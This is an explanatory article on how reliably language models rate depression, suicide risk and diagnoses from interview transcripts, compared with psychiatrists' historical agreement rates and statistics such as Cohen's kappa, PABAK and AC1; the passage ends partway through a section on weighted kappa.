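# Test-retest and inter-rater reliability of mental health assessments made by language models

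## What it means for a language model's assessment to be reliable

Researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make mental health assessments from interview transcripts, clinical notes and recorded speech. An assessment may be a diagnosis, a depression score or an estimate of suicide risk. It is reliable to the degree that repeated or parallel measurements of the same people agree. Psychiatrists have worried about the reliability of their own diagnoses for more than half a century, and most of the terms used to discuss reliability in models come from them.

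In an invented example, a woman talks to an interviewer for half an hour about bad sleep, a job she no longer enjoys and evenings when she can't face cooking. A language model receives the transcript, with instructions to fill in the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8) on her behalf. The questionnaire rates how often she has had each symptom of depression over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 10 or more is a positive screen. The model returns a total of 11. When it receives the same transcript and instructions again, it returns 8. Only the first score would send her for further assessment.

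In practice, disagreements can be larger when the model or its instructions also change. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Baihan Lin (2026) combined 11 small open models with various ways of prompting and scoring them to make 880 raters, then applied all of them to the same 189 interviews. Half of the raters screened one participant positive for depression, although that person's self-reported PHQ-8 total was 5, well below the threshold.

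Here the model is the rater and the person assessed is a human being. Other studies give personality tests to the models themselves or have them play patients. Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats these as separate research goals that need different evidence. For example, *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports that two generations of the same simulated patient fell in different PHQ-8 severity categories about 35% of the time. That figure measures how much a simulated patient varies between generations, so it should not be quoted as an error rate for rating real patients.

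### From interview to decision

A clinic receives a score only after several steps, each of which can change it. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, carried out nearly all of these steps in one experiment. They started with recordings of 111 people in Scotland, who had each spoken for a minute or two about daily life during the COVID-19 lockdown and filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS) the same day. Other projects start with longer material. The interviews in *LLAMADRS* (2025) lasted about thirty minutes, while Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores*, used clinicians' notes.

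Transcribing speech always loses some information. Whisper, the speech recognition program that Loweimi and colleagues used, tends to drop hesitations such as "erm". One of their models, Phi-4, had been giving "erm" too much weight as a sign of anxiety, so its anxiety scores tracked the questionnaire slightly better on the worst automatic transcripts than on the human ones (correlations of 0.50 and 0.47). Transcripts also leave out faces and movements. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 transcripts of three acted interviews, while clinicians watched the videos. On nine symptoms that a rater has to see, such as motor restlessness, the model answered "not assessable" 63% of the time, which is sensible given that it had only text. Individual clinicians gave that answer about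 4% of the time.

The next choice is what instructions to give the model. The prompt in the Scottish study told the model to act as a clinical psychologist and linguist, set out four steps of analysis, gave the range of the scale and asked for keywords from the transcript as evidence. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026), a system for depression trials, first cuts the transcript into segments that match the symptoms on the rating scale and then estimates each symptom's severity. Someone also has to decide whether the model sees the interviewer's questions or only the patient's words, and whether it answers in digits or letters.

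The model then produces an answer, and a scoring rule turns it into a number. The model can make mistakes even when adding up scores. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (*A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, 2026) had GPT-4o, in the version available in November 2024, score ten simulated patients on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale in three separate sessions. They counted six errors in its totals in the first session, four in the second and none in the third. Using ordinary software to add the scores removes this source of error. Many studies also combine several runs, where a run is one complete answer to one prompt about one case. Loweimi and colleagues averaged three runs when they compared scores with the questionnaire, and Lenz and colleagues took a majority vote of three. An average of three runs varies less than a single run, so a clinic that runs the model once can learn little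 from the reliability of the average.

A cut-off converts the score into a category, which informs a decision. On each subscale of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), 0–7 is normal, 8–10 borderline and 11–21 clinical. A one-point difference between repeated assessments changes the category only if it crosses a cut-off, as it does from 10 to 11 but not from 3 to 4. Reliability is a property of the whole rater configuration, which consists of the model and its version, instructions, answer format, settings, software and scoring rule.

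### Sampling and temperature

The invented woman got two scores because of how models write. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Usually the pick is a weighted random draw, which is what "sampling" means. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

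$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Lower temperatures push probability towards the favourite. At 0, by convention, the software simply takes the most probable token.

Suppose that for the question about tiredness the model gives the ratings 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.15, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. At temperature 1, two runs produce the same rating about 37% of the time. At 0.5 they match about 53% of the time, and at 0 both should always produce a 1. Now suppose all eight questions have these probabilities and the draws are independent. Totals at temperature 1 average 10, and nearly half of all pairs of runs fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. At temperature 0 the total is 8 every time, a repeatable negative screen that hides how divided the probabilities were. If the software instead skips sampling and computes the probability-weighted average of each rating (Baihan Lin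 used this method for many of the 880 raters), the total is 10, a positive screen.

The measured effect of temperature on reliability depends a good deal on the prompt. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, ran Mixtral-8x7B thirty times per setting on 100 chat histories from a German crisis line for young people. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, agreement between runs about who was at low risk fell from 0.97 at temperature 0 to 0.61 at temperature 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the prompt instead supplied worked examples, agreement fell only from 0.98 to 0.87. A likely explanation is that written reasoning involves many more random draws, any of which can change the rest of the answer.

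A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Zhicheng Lin lists rounding differences in computer arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and silent model updates as causes, and considers the updates the worst of them. Rounding alone may have little effect. When Baihan Lin re-ran a set of prompts with no sampling, the totals moved by a median of 0.003 points and at most 0.68, and one screening decision in 500 changed.

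### Four kinds of output

"The model's assessment" can mean four different things, and agreement on one of them doesn't carry over to the others.

- **A diagnosis** puts the person in a category, such as bipolar disorder, or states whether they meet the criteria for one. Two raters either match or they don't, although some mismatches are clinically closer than others.
- **A severity score** places the person on a scale. The Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) has ten items, each from 0 to 6, for a total of up to 60; a total of 20 to 34 means moderate depression and 35 or more means severe.
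- **A risk rating** sorts people by danger. The Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, which Thomas and colleagues used, asks whether each of 16 risk factors is present, gives five of them triple weight and turns the sum into one of four levels from low to very high.
- **Item-by-item symptom ratings** keep the detail. Lenz and colleagues had their raters mark each of 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable.

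Total scores can be much more accurate than the item scores they add up, because errors on different items cancel out. In the Hamilton scale study by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o's averaged total scores agreed almost perfectly with the scores written into the patients' scripts, with an intraclass correlation (the share of score variance that reflects real differences between people) of 0.97. But it matched the scripts perfectly on only two of the 21 items. A clinician who wants to know about a particular symptom, such as whether a patient is sleeping, needs the score for that item.

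### Matching psychiatry's terms to models

In each established form of reliability, one thing varies while others are held constant, so we can apply it to language models by identifying what varies.

| Notion in psychiatry | With clinicians | With models | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of a rater with itself | One clinician rates a recording twice | Repeat runs of one configuration | Random draws and computing noise |
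| Parallel-forms reliability | Two equivalent versions of a test | Reworded instructions with the same meaning | The wording |
| Inter-rater reliability | Two clinicians assess the same people | Another model, or a clinician, assesses the same people | The rater |
| No close equivalent | – | A new model version or new software | The rater, perhaps under an unchanged name |
| Test-retest reliability | Two interviews on separate occasions | Two interviews, each with its own transcript and rating | The patient's account, the interview and the rating |

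The parallel-forms row applies to prompts that differ in wording but set the same task. Telling a model that it is an experienced psychiatrist doesn't change the task, but telling it to rate every symptom the patient didn't mention as absent changes the rules of assessment, so the score should be expected to differ. Baihan Lin tested both kinds of instruction and kept them separate for this reason.

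Published papers don't always use the terms in the table. Zhicheng Lin and *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, a study of how models grade clinical summaries, both use "test-retest reliability" for independent runs of one prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, which measured people's daily stress from short text entries, submitted each entry five times and called the result "repeatability". "Repeatability" is the better term, and "repeat-run agreement" means the same thing and leaves "test-retest" for its older meaning.

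### Why a second run is not a second interview

In psychiatry, a test-retest study assesses the same patient twice. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes this design in the trials of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, where two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. In Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability*, Helena Kraemer, a statistician who consulted for the manual's task force, explained that the trials used separate interviews because clinicians apply criteria inconsistently and patients also present differently from one day to the next. If several raters assess the same material, the study captures only the clinicians' inconsistency and overestimates reliability. The interval between interviews has to be short enough that the patient's condition is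 unlikely to have changed, since otherwise a real recovery would look like measurement error.

Re-running a transcript freezes the patient's account. Whatever she forgot to mention that day, and whatever the interviewer failed to ask, is missing from every run. A simple model of the scores shows what this does to the figures. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance due to lasting differences between people, $\sigma_o^2$ the variance due to the occasion (the day, the questions, what the person chose to disclose), and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance between runs on the same transcript. Then

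$$\text{repeat-run agreement} = \frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_o^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_o^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{test-retest reliability} = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_o^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

When the same transcript is scored repeatedly, differences due to the occasion are counted as differences between people. If the variances due to person, occasion and run were 16, 6 and 1, repeat-run agreement would be 0.96 and test-retest reliability 0.70. These values are made up, but under this variance model test-retest reliability can never be higher than repeat-run agreement. Low repeat-run agreement therefore implies low test-retest reliability, but high repeat-run agreement doesn't show whether test-retest reliability is also high.

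The occasion term may not be small, because the content of an interview strongly affects how well a model can score it. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), models estimated how many diagnostic criteria for depression people met. Their estimates correlated 0.90 with the actual totals when the models read structured diagnostic interviews, which ask about those criteria directly, and 0.57 when they read life-history interviews. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* likewise found that models scored people at risk for schizophrenia less accurately from open conversations than from semi-structured interviews. These comparisons are between different types of interview, so they don't estimate the variation between two interviews of the same type, which a test-retest study would have to measure. Using models would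 remove one problem from such a study, because a model in a fresh session has no record of the first interview, which a clinician would remember.

Fixed material is still the right choice when a study tests only the rater. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave doctors in 19 countries identical written cases to remove differences in interview style and patient disclosure.

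### Consistent and wrong

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture, and a rater can be perfectly reliable without it. A program that gave every transcript a PHQ-8 total of 4 would produce identical scores on every retest. In the study by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o came close to this on the Hamilton item for weight loss. It gave all ten simulated patients a 0, although the correct scores varied and the human experts scored all ten correctly.

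With the simplest prompt at temperature 0, the Mixtral model that Thomas and colleagues tested classified the same callers as being at very high suicide risk every time it was run. Its sensitivity for that group was 0.06, meaning that it identified about 6% of the callers whom clinicians had placed in that group by majority rating. A service that checked only the model's consistency would have missed this problem.

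A constant error can also leave the ranking of patients intact. Baihan Lin compares a rater with such an error to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero, which may put people in the right order but still place too many of them above the cutoff. Internal consistency, which measures whether a rater's scores for the eight symptoms rise and fall together, is even less reassuring. The median among the 880 raters was high, at 0.91 out of 1, but across raters internal consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well they separated people with positive and negative screens. A model can be internally consistent but wrong if it bases all eight scores on the same mistaken overall impression.

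Agreement between runs, estimated at temperature 1, correlated more strongly with the same measure of accuracy (0.76), so among these small open models, those with less consistent ratings also tended to be less accurate. Accuracy here means agreement with a reference standard, which has errors of its own. Baihan Lin used participants' questionnaire answers as the standard rather than a clinician's diagnosis, and when a model and a questionnaire disagree about someone, the questionnaire is sometimes wrong.

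## How well clinicians agree with one another

The other common reference standard for a model is a clinician's diagnosis, but clinicians disagree with one another too, and how much they disagree depends heavily on the study's design. Studies usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For major depression alone, kappa ranges from 0.28 to 0.77 in the studies below, which is wide enough that someone could make the same model look good or bad by choosing which human figure to compare it with.

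### From disagreement to explicit criteria

Around 1950, psychiatrists began measuring how often they disagreed on diagnoses. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently. The two gave the same specific diagnosis 54% of the time, which was significantly above chance, and 81% of the time when both felt certain. The same five researchers attributed 62.5% of the disagreements to the classification system, the first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history of an early set of diagnostic rules, describes agreement in the first studies as hardly better than chance, which seems a little harsh given the 1962 results.

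Hospitals in New York and London reported very different proportions of patients with schizophrenia and manic-depressive illness, which could have reflected differences in the patients or in the psychiatrists. Kendell, Cooper and colleagues (1971), in *The Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, showed the same videotaped interviews with eight people, three American and five English, to large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two countries' audiences disagreed badly about some of the eight. The Americans had a much broader concept of schizophrenia, which included part of what the British called depressive illness and a good deal of mania, neurosis and personality disorder. Surís, Holliday and North (2016), in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, describe a related study that used interviews,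 videotapes and case records and concluded that many New York patients diagnosed with schizophrenia would have been diagnosed with manic-depressive illness in London.

If Kendell and colleagues had compared American psychiatrists only with one another, they could have found good agreement and missed the problem, because the Americans shared the broad concept. Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues (2013) recall in *DSM-5* a common remark that a patient's diagnosis used to depend mainly on where the psychiatrist had trained. Two language models that were trained on much the same text could agree for the same reason.

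Spitzer and Fleiss (1974), in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, reanalyzed earlier agreement studies using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and found poor reliability for most diagnoses. They argued that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". This is slightly too strong, since a noisy diagnosis still carries some information, but the noise limits how well it can predict the course of an illness or the response to treatment.

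By then a group at Washington University in St. Louis was writing explicit criteria, which list the symptoms that count towards each disorder and how many a patient must have. Robert Spitzer built on that work for DSM-III, the third edition of the manual, published in 1980. Researchers also developed structured interviews, which specify the questions as well as the criteria.

### Where disagreements come from

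If the invented woman with the bad sleep sees two psychiatrists a week apart and only the first diagnoses major depression, she may have changed between visits. Perhaps she slept better that week, or was too embarrassed to repeat what she had said about her job. The psychiatrists may also have drawn different information out of her. For example, the second may have been the only one to ask about past spells of unusual energy, and so the only one with reason to consider bipolar disorder.

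Even when two clinicians have the same information about a patient, they can interpret it differently. One takes a long pause as a sign of slowed thinking, while the other thinks the patient is choosing her words. They can also agree on what they observed but apply different criteria to it. For example, both note that she has stopped cooking, but only one considers this enough to count as a loss of interest.

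Explicit criteria mostly help with the last of these problems. They don't make two interviewers ask the same questions, which seems to matter a good deal. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews* (Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues, 2023) pooled 13 studies that compared diagnoses from standardized instruments with diagnoses from clinicians' ordinary interviews. The mean kappa was 0.41, with individual results from 0.12 to 0.66. The review covered only schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which the researchers picked because psychiatrists around the world largely share those concepts. They expected lower agreement on other disorders.

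They favor the explanation that a clinician who asks freely uncovers different facts from one who follows a script, even when both apply the same criteria. The evidence for this is indirect. Some standardized instruments were screening questionnaires that patients filled in themselves, and only eight studies gave the interval between the two assessments. None of the factors they tested, such as hospital type or patients' average age, explained much of the variation. The figure is still useful because it shows how much an ordinary clinical diagnosis can differ from a research diagnosis of the same person.

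### Three designs

The simplest way to measure agreement is joint rating, in which one clinician interviews the patient and a second sits in or watches a recording. The raters can then differ only in what they observe and which criteria they apply. The second rater can probably also use the interviewer's follow-up questions to guess what the interviewer is thinking, which would raise agreement further.

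In the second design, two clinicians interview the same patient on separate days, so all four sources can affect the result. The third design repeats a structured interview, usually with a different interviewer. The patient's account can still vary, but the script removes much of the variation in what interviewers ask and how they apply the criteria.

A made-up example shows how much a study's design can affect kappa. In it, two psychiatrists would agree about every recorded interview, so joint rating gives a kappa of 1. One psychiatrist interviews 100 patients and diagnoses depression in 30. The other interviews the same patients a week later, when 6 of the 30 mention too few symptoms to qualify and 6 of the other 70 mention enough. The psychiatrists now agree on 88 patients. Chance alone would produce 58 agreements, so kappa is 0.71, and the drop is due entirely to changes in what the patients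 reported.

In practice, the difference between joint rating and retesting can be smaller. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* summarizes results from both designs for the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID-5), the latest version of the most widely used research interview. In joint interviews, most diagnoses had a kappa above 0.75, and raters' agreement on who did not have a disorder was above 98% for every diagnosis. When a second interviewer conducted a new interview, that agreement stayed above 92%, and kappa still reached 0.75 for major depression, bipolar disorder, mood disorders as a group and psychotic disorders.

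*Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* (Hoyer, Voss and colleagues, 2020) used the third design. Trained interviewers asked 60 people the same computer-guided questions twice, about nine days apart, without knowing the earlier result. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.55 for anxiety disorders as a group. The depression figure is rough because the sample was small (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.95). The interviews also assessed whether people had ever had the disorder, which rarely changes in nine days, although what a person remembers can change.

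*Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)* reports how consistently human interviewers scored depression severity on the PHQ-9, which is the PHQ-8 plus a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. When the same interviewer came back about four days later, the two scores correlated at 0.88. When a different interviewer came back after about ten days, the intraclass correlation was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The change of interviewer may not explain the drop, because the time between interviews and the statistic also changed. On the IDSS, the study's new scale, the figures were 0.87 with the same interviewer and 0.90 with a different one.

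### The DSM-5 field trials

The trials for the manual's fifth edition used separate interviews and tried to stay close to ordinary practice. Psychiatric News (2012) reported that 279 clinicians at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada took part between October 2010 and February 2012. Researchers recruited consecutive patients, including those with several disorders or an unclear clinical picture, whom earlier trials had often left out. They randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians who didn't know of any previous diagnosis. The two interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart. Each clinician interviewed the patient in the usual way and then filled in a computer checklist of the diagnostic criteria.

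*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives results for 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a reasonably precise estimate. A selection of the adult results:

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
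| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

Suppose two clinicians assess the same people, and each diagnoses a disorder in 30% of them. At a kappa of 0.28, the second clinician would confirm only about half of the first clinician's diagnoses, and would diagnose the disorder in 22% of the people the first had found not to have it. At a kappa of 0.67, those figures would be 77% and 10%.

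The depression result is surprising because the criteria for major depression hadn't changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't be the cause. The investigators attribute it to overlap between disorders. At the Houston site, most patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalized anxiety had at least two of the four. One clinician might diagnose all four in a patient, while another decides that PTSD accounts for every symptom. They would then agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three. Houston's results fit this explanation well, with a kappa of 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression. But agreement on depression was lowest in San Antonio, which had no PTSD results, so if overlap explains the disagreement there too, it must have involved other disorders.

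Agreement also varied widely between sites. For borderline personality disorder, clinicians reached 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, using the same manual and trial procedures. A single "human level" of agreement for a diagnosis is therefore an average over sites that can differ a lot.

Clinicians in the trials also rated individual symptoms. They rated psychosis in adults with good reliability but were less reliable about suicide in patients of all ages. The lower reliability is a problem for anyone who uses clinicians' risk ratings to judge a model.

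### How much agreement is enough

The argument about the trials began in January 2012, before the results came out, when the trials' designers, Helena Kraemer and colleagues, published their expectations. A kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", 0.6 to 0.8 would be cause for celebration, 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They based this on the few comparable studies in the rest of medicine. When two doctors separately examined the same patients, kappa was 0.36 to 0.60 for spotting anaemia from the lining of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

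Critics thought this was far too lenient. A commentary in Psychiatric Times called it "a drastic lowering of the bar" that would take psychiatry back more than thirty years. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, pointed out that the skin infection researchers had described their own agreement as poor. Two of these three critics had run the DSM-III field trial, where separate interviews gave an overall kappa of 0.66. They concluded that ordinary clinicians can reach 0.6 and anything lower is a cause for concern.

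In a reply printed beside the letter, Kraemer and colleagues argued that the old figure was probably inflated. Clinicians in the DSM-III trial had picked their own patients, and the organizers had trusted each pair of clinicians not to confer. Only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more cases, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.65, while each of the four perfect kappas came from three or fewer cases. Kraemer and colleagues defended kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 mainly for rare disorders, where a small amount of random error can hide a weak signal.

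The DSM-III comparison is weak for the reasons that Kraemer and colleagues gave. But their defence of low values doesn't cover the most awkward one, for major depression, because that disorder isn't rare. Between 19% and 37% of patients had it at the four adult sites that tested it. The verdict on the trials as a whole also depends on the standard used. Only five of the 23 diagnoses reached the 0.6 that Spitzer and colleagues wanted. Nine fell below 0.4, which psychiatric researchers had traditionally called poor, but the investigators labelled only three of those nine unacceptable.

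### What the pooled studies add

As expected, structured interviews produce higher agreement on average than the DSM-5 trials found. In May 2026 Weiyi Xie and colleagues at McMaster University published a meta-analysis in *JAMA Network Open* of studies that gave people the same standardized interview twice. HealthDay (2026) reports that it covered 46 studies and 8,146 people, with a pooled kappa of 0.69. Agreement was somewhat higher for substance use disorders (0.72) than for other mental disorders (0.65). Kappa ranged from 0.59 for hallucinogens to 0.81 for opioids among the substance use disorders, and from 0.55 for psychoses other than mood disorders to 0.74 for bipolar disorder among the other mental disorders.

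Gizmodo quotes the researchers' warning that a second interview would end up "reversing initial diagnostic findings for a substantial proportion of patients". If 30% of patients receive the diagnosis at each interview, as before, the average kappa of 0.69 means that a second interview would fail to confirm about 22% of positive diagnoses. That is a lot for an instrument that researchers treat as the standard, although it is less than half the rate for depression in the DSM-5 trials. Kappa also varied widely between studies, and neither small samples nor the length of the retest interval explained the variation. Laura Duncan, the senior author, thinks that the interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on a person's inner experience.

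Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, pooled 93 studies of agreement between raters. Kappa was 0.73 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 0.70 for psychotic disorders, 0.65 for both anxiety disorders and personality disorders, and 0.60 for PTSD. These values are no higher overall than those of Xie and colleagues, even though joint rating may inflate agreement. This is weak evidence about the effect of the design, because the two reviews pooled different studies, with different patients and interviews. The personality disorder figure needs particular caution because most of the evidence for it comes from recordings.

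PTSD had the lowest agreement in this review and almost the highest among adults in the DSM-5 trials. The trials tested PTSD at centres for military veterans in Dallas and Houston, where more than 40% of patients had it and clinicians presumably knew it well. The reliability of the same diagnosis seems to vary from clinic to clinic.

### Choosing a fair comparison for a model

A fair human figure comes from a study in which the same things could vary as in the test of the model.

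| Test of the model | Closest human equivalent | Human figures |
|---|---|---|
| Same transcript, run again or with reworded instructions | One clinician rates a recording twice | Rarely measured in psychiatry |
| Same transcript, rated by another model, a new version or a clinician | Two clinicians rate one recording | Kappa above 0.75 for most SCID-5 diagnoses |
| Two structured interviews, each rated separately | A structured interview, repeated | Kappa 0.69 on average; intraclass correlation 0.77 for PHQ-9 scores |
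| Two ordinary clinical interviews, each rated separately | The DSM-5 field trials | Kappa 0.28 for major depression, 0.67 for PTSD |
| Diagnosis from a structured interview, compared with the one in the patient's notes | Structured against ordinary interviews | Kappa 0.41 for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder |

The first and fourth rows of the table aren't directly comparable. A model that agrees with itself at 0.95 on a fixed transcript isn't necessarily more reliable than psychiatrists who reached 0.28 for depression across two separate interviews. The right comparison would be a psychiatrist who rates the same recording twice, but psychiatrists have seldom measured this because a clinician is likely to remember the patient. In other branches of medicine, doctors who reread the same test material commonly reach 0.6 to 0.8, which a model should at least match.

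The second row also needs careful reading, because the clinicians and the model may not have rated the same material. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, for example, the clinicians watched a video and the model read only a transcript. A fairer test would give the clinicians the transcript as well, or give everyone the same written case, as Boberg and colleagues did.

The fifth row matters most for studies that use medical records as the reference standard. If agreement between diagnoses from structured interviews and those in the notes is only about 0.41, a model that reads structured interviews may score poorly against the notes even when it assesses the interviews well. A model that scores much higher may have learned the habits of the clinicians who wrote the notes.

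## The statistics used to measure agreement

Besides kappa, studies of language models report intraclass correlations, Krippendorff's alpha and percent agreement. These statistics can differ widely for the same ratings, so anyone who compares a model's 0.8 with a clinician's 0.6 needs to know which statistic each number represents and how varied the patients were.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose a model and a clinician each read interviews with 100 patients at a mood clinic and decide who has depression. Both say yes to 20 patients and no to 70. Of the remaining 10, the model alone diagnoses five and the clinician alone diagnoses the other five. They agree on 90 of the 100 patients, so raw agreement is 90%.

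Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Each rater diagnosed 25% of the patients. Two raters who picked patients at random at that rate would agree on a yes 6.25% of the time and on a no 56.25% of the time, or 62.5% in all. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = 0.73.$$

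Kappa measures how far raters' agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could. If two raters would agree on 62.5% of cases by chance and actually agree on 90%, they beat chance by 27.5 percentage points out of a possible 37.5, so kappa is 0.73. A negative kappa means that raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

Now the same pair screens 100 people from the general population. Both say yes to 2 people and no to 88, and the 10 disagreements again split evenly. Raw agreement is still 90%, but each rater says yes to only 7 people, so chance would produce 87% agreement, and kappa is 0.23.

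### The prevalence problem

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether 60 dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of the 60 left eyes, but nearly all of those were passes, and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that the 53 agreements split about evenly between passes and fails, and kappa rose to 0.77 with the same seven disagreements.

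The two vets also differed in strictness. One failed two left eyes and the other failed seven, and with those totals kappa could not have exceeded 0.41. When a model diagnoses depression much more often than a clinician does, the highest possible kappa is limited in the same way.

Researchers often use one of two adjusted measures. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 50% for every sample, which reduces the formula to $2p_o - 1$. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average proportion of yeses, so chance agreement shrinks as a condition becomes rarer. The table shows both measures for the mood clinic, the screening programme, and two raters who each flag 5% of people at random.

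| Measure | Mood clinic | Screening programme | Random raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on yes | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Agreement on no | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The random raters score slightly higher than the pair at the mood clinic on both adjusted measures. This is a serious objection to using either measure alone for a rare condition, where nearly all the agreement is about people whom neither rater flagged. Kowalska and colleagues mention a related criticism, that adjusted values describe an ideal situation instead of the clinical setting that produced the data. The low kappa in the screening programme reflects a real problem, because the clinician would confirm only two of the model's seven positives.

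Still, kappas from a specialist clinic and a general population aren't comparable, and the adjusted measures address that problem. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of street images, recommends reporting PABAK alongside kappa, which seems sensible. The last two rows of the table, agreement on yes and agreement on no, are probably more useful to a clinician. If $a$ is the number of cases where both ratings are yes, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of the two kinds of disagreement, agreement on yes is $2a/(2a+b+c)$. The formula for agreement on no replaces $a$ with the number of cases where both ratings are no.

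Adjusting kappa for prevalence and bias, which gives a statistic called PABAK, can change the result greatly or hardly at all. In *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders*, a study of computerized reminders about patient care, one reminder had a kappa of 0.10 and a PABAK of 0.85. Another, with a more even split of answers, had a kappa of 0.34 and a PABAK of 0.33.

Studies of models have the same problem. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss:20b, a small open model, identify the substances mentioned in child welfare records. For inhalants, its agreement with a human reviewer had a kappa of 0.42 and a PABAK of 0.57. But the researchers sampled 100 records that the model had marked positive and 200 that it had marked negative, so they set the proportion of positives themselves. Neither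 figure measures how well the model and reviewer would agree on ordinary records, where inhalants are rare.

Perron and colleagues report agreement between repeat runs only as percentages, but kappa can be calculated from their counts. It is about 0.83 for stimulants and 0.98 for cannabis, although raw agreement differs by only five percentage points. The counts give raw agreement of 94% and 99%, slightly higher than the published percentages.

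A very common category can also lower kappa. For this reason, *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used AC1 to measure agreement among three clinicians who judged whether 791 health conversations were about mental health. AC1 was 0.79. At least two of the three clinicians said yes to about 75% of the conversations. If each clinician said yes at roughly that rate, the same level of agreement would give a kappa of about 0.65.

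### Ordered ratings, extra raters and missing answers

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. This makes little sense for suicide risk, because a disagreement between "low" and "very high" is much more dangerous than one between "low" and "moderate". Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. A two-level gap counts twice as much as a one-level gap with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights.

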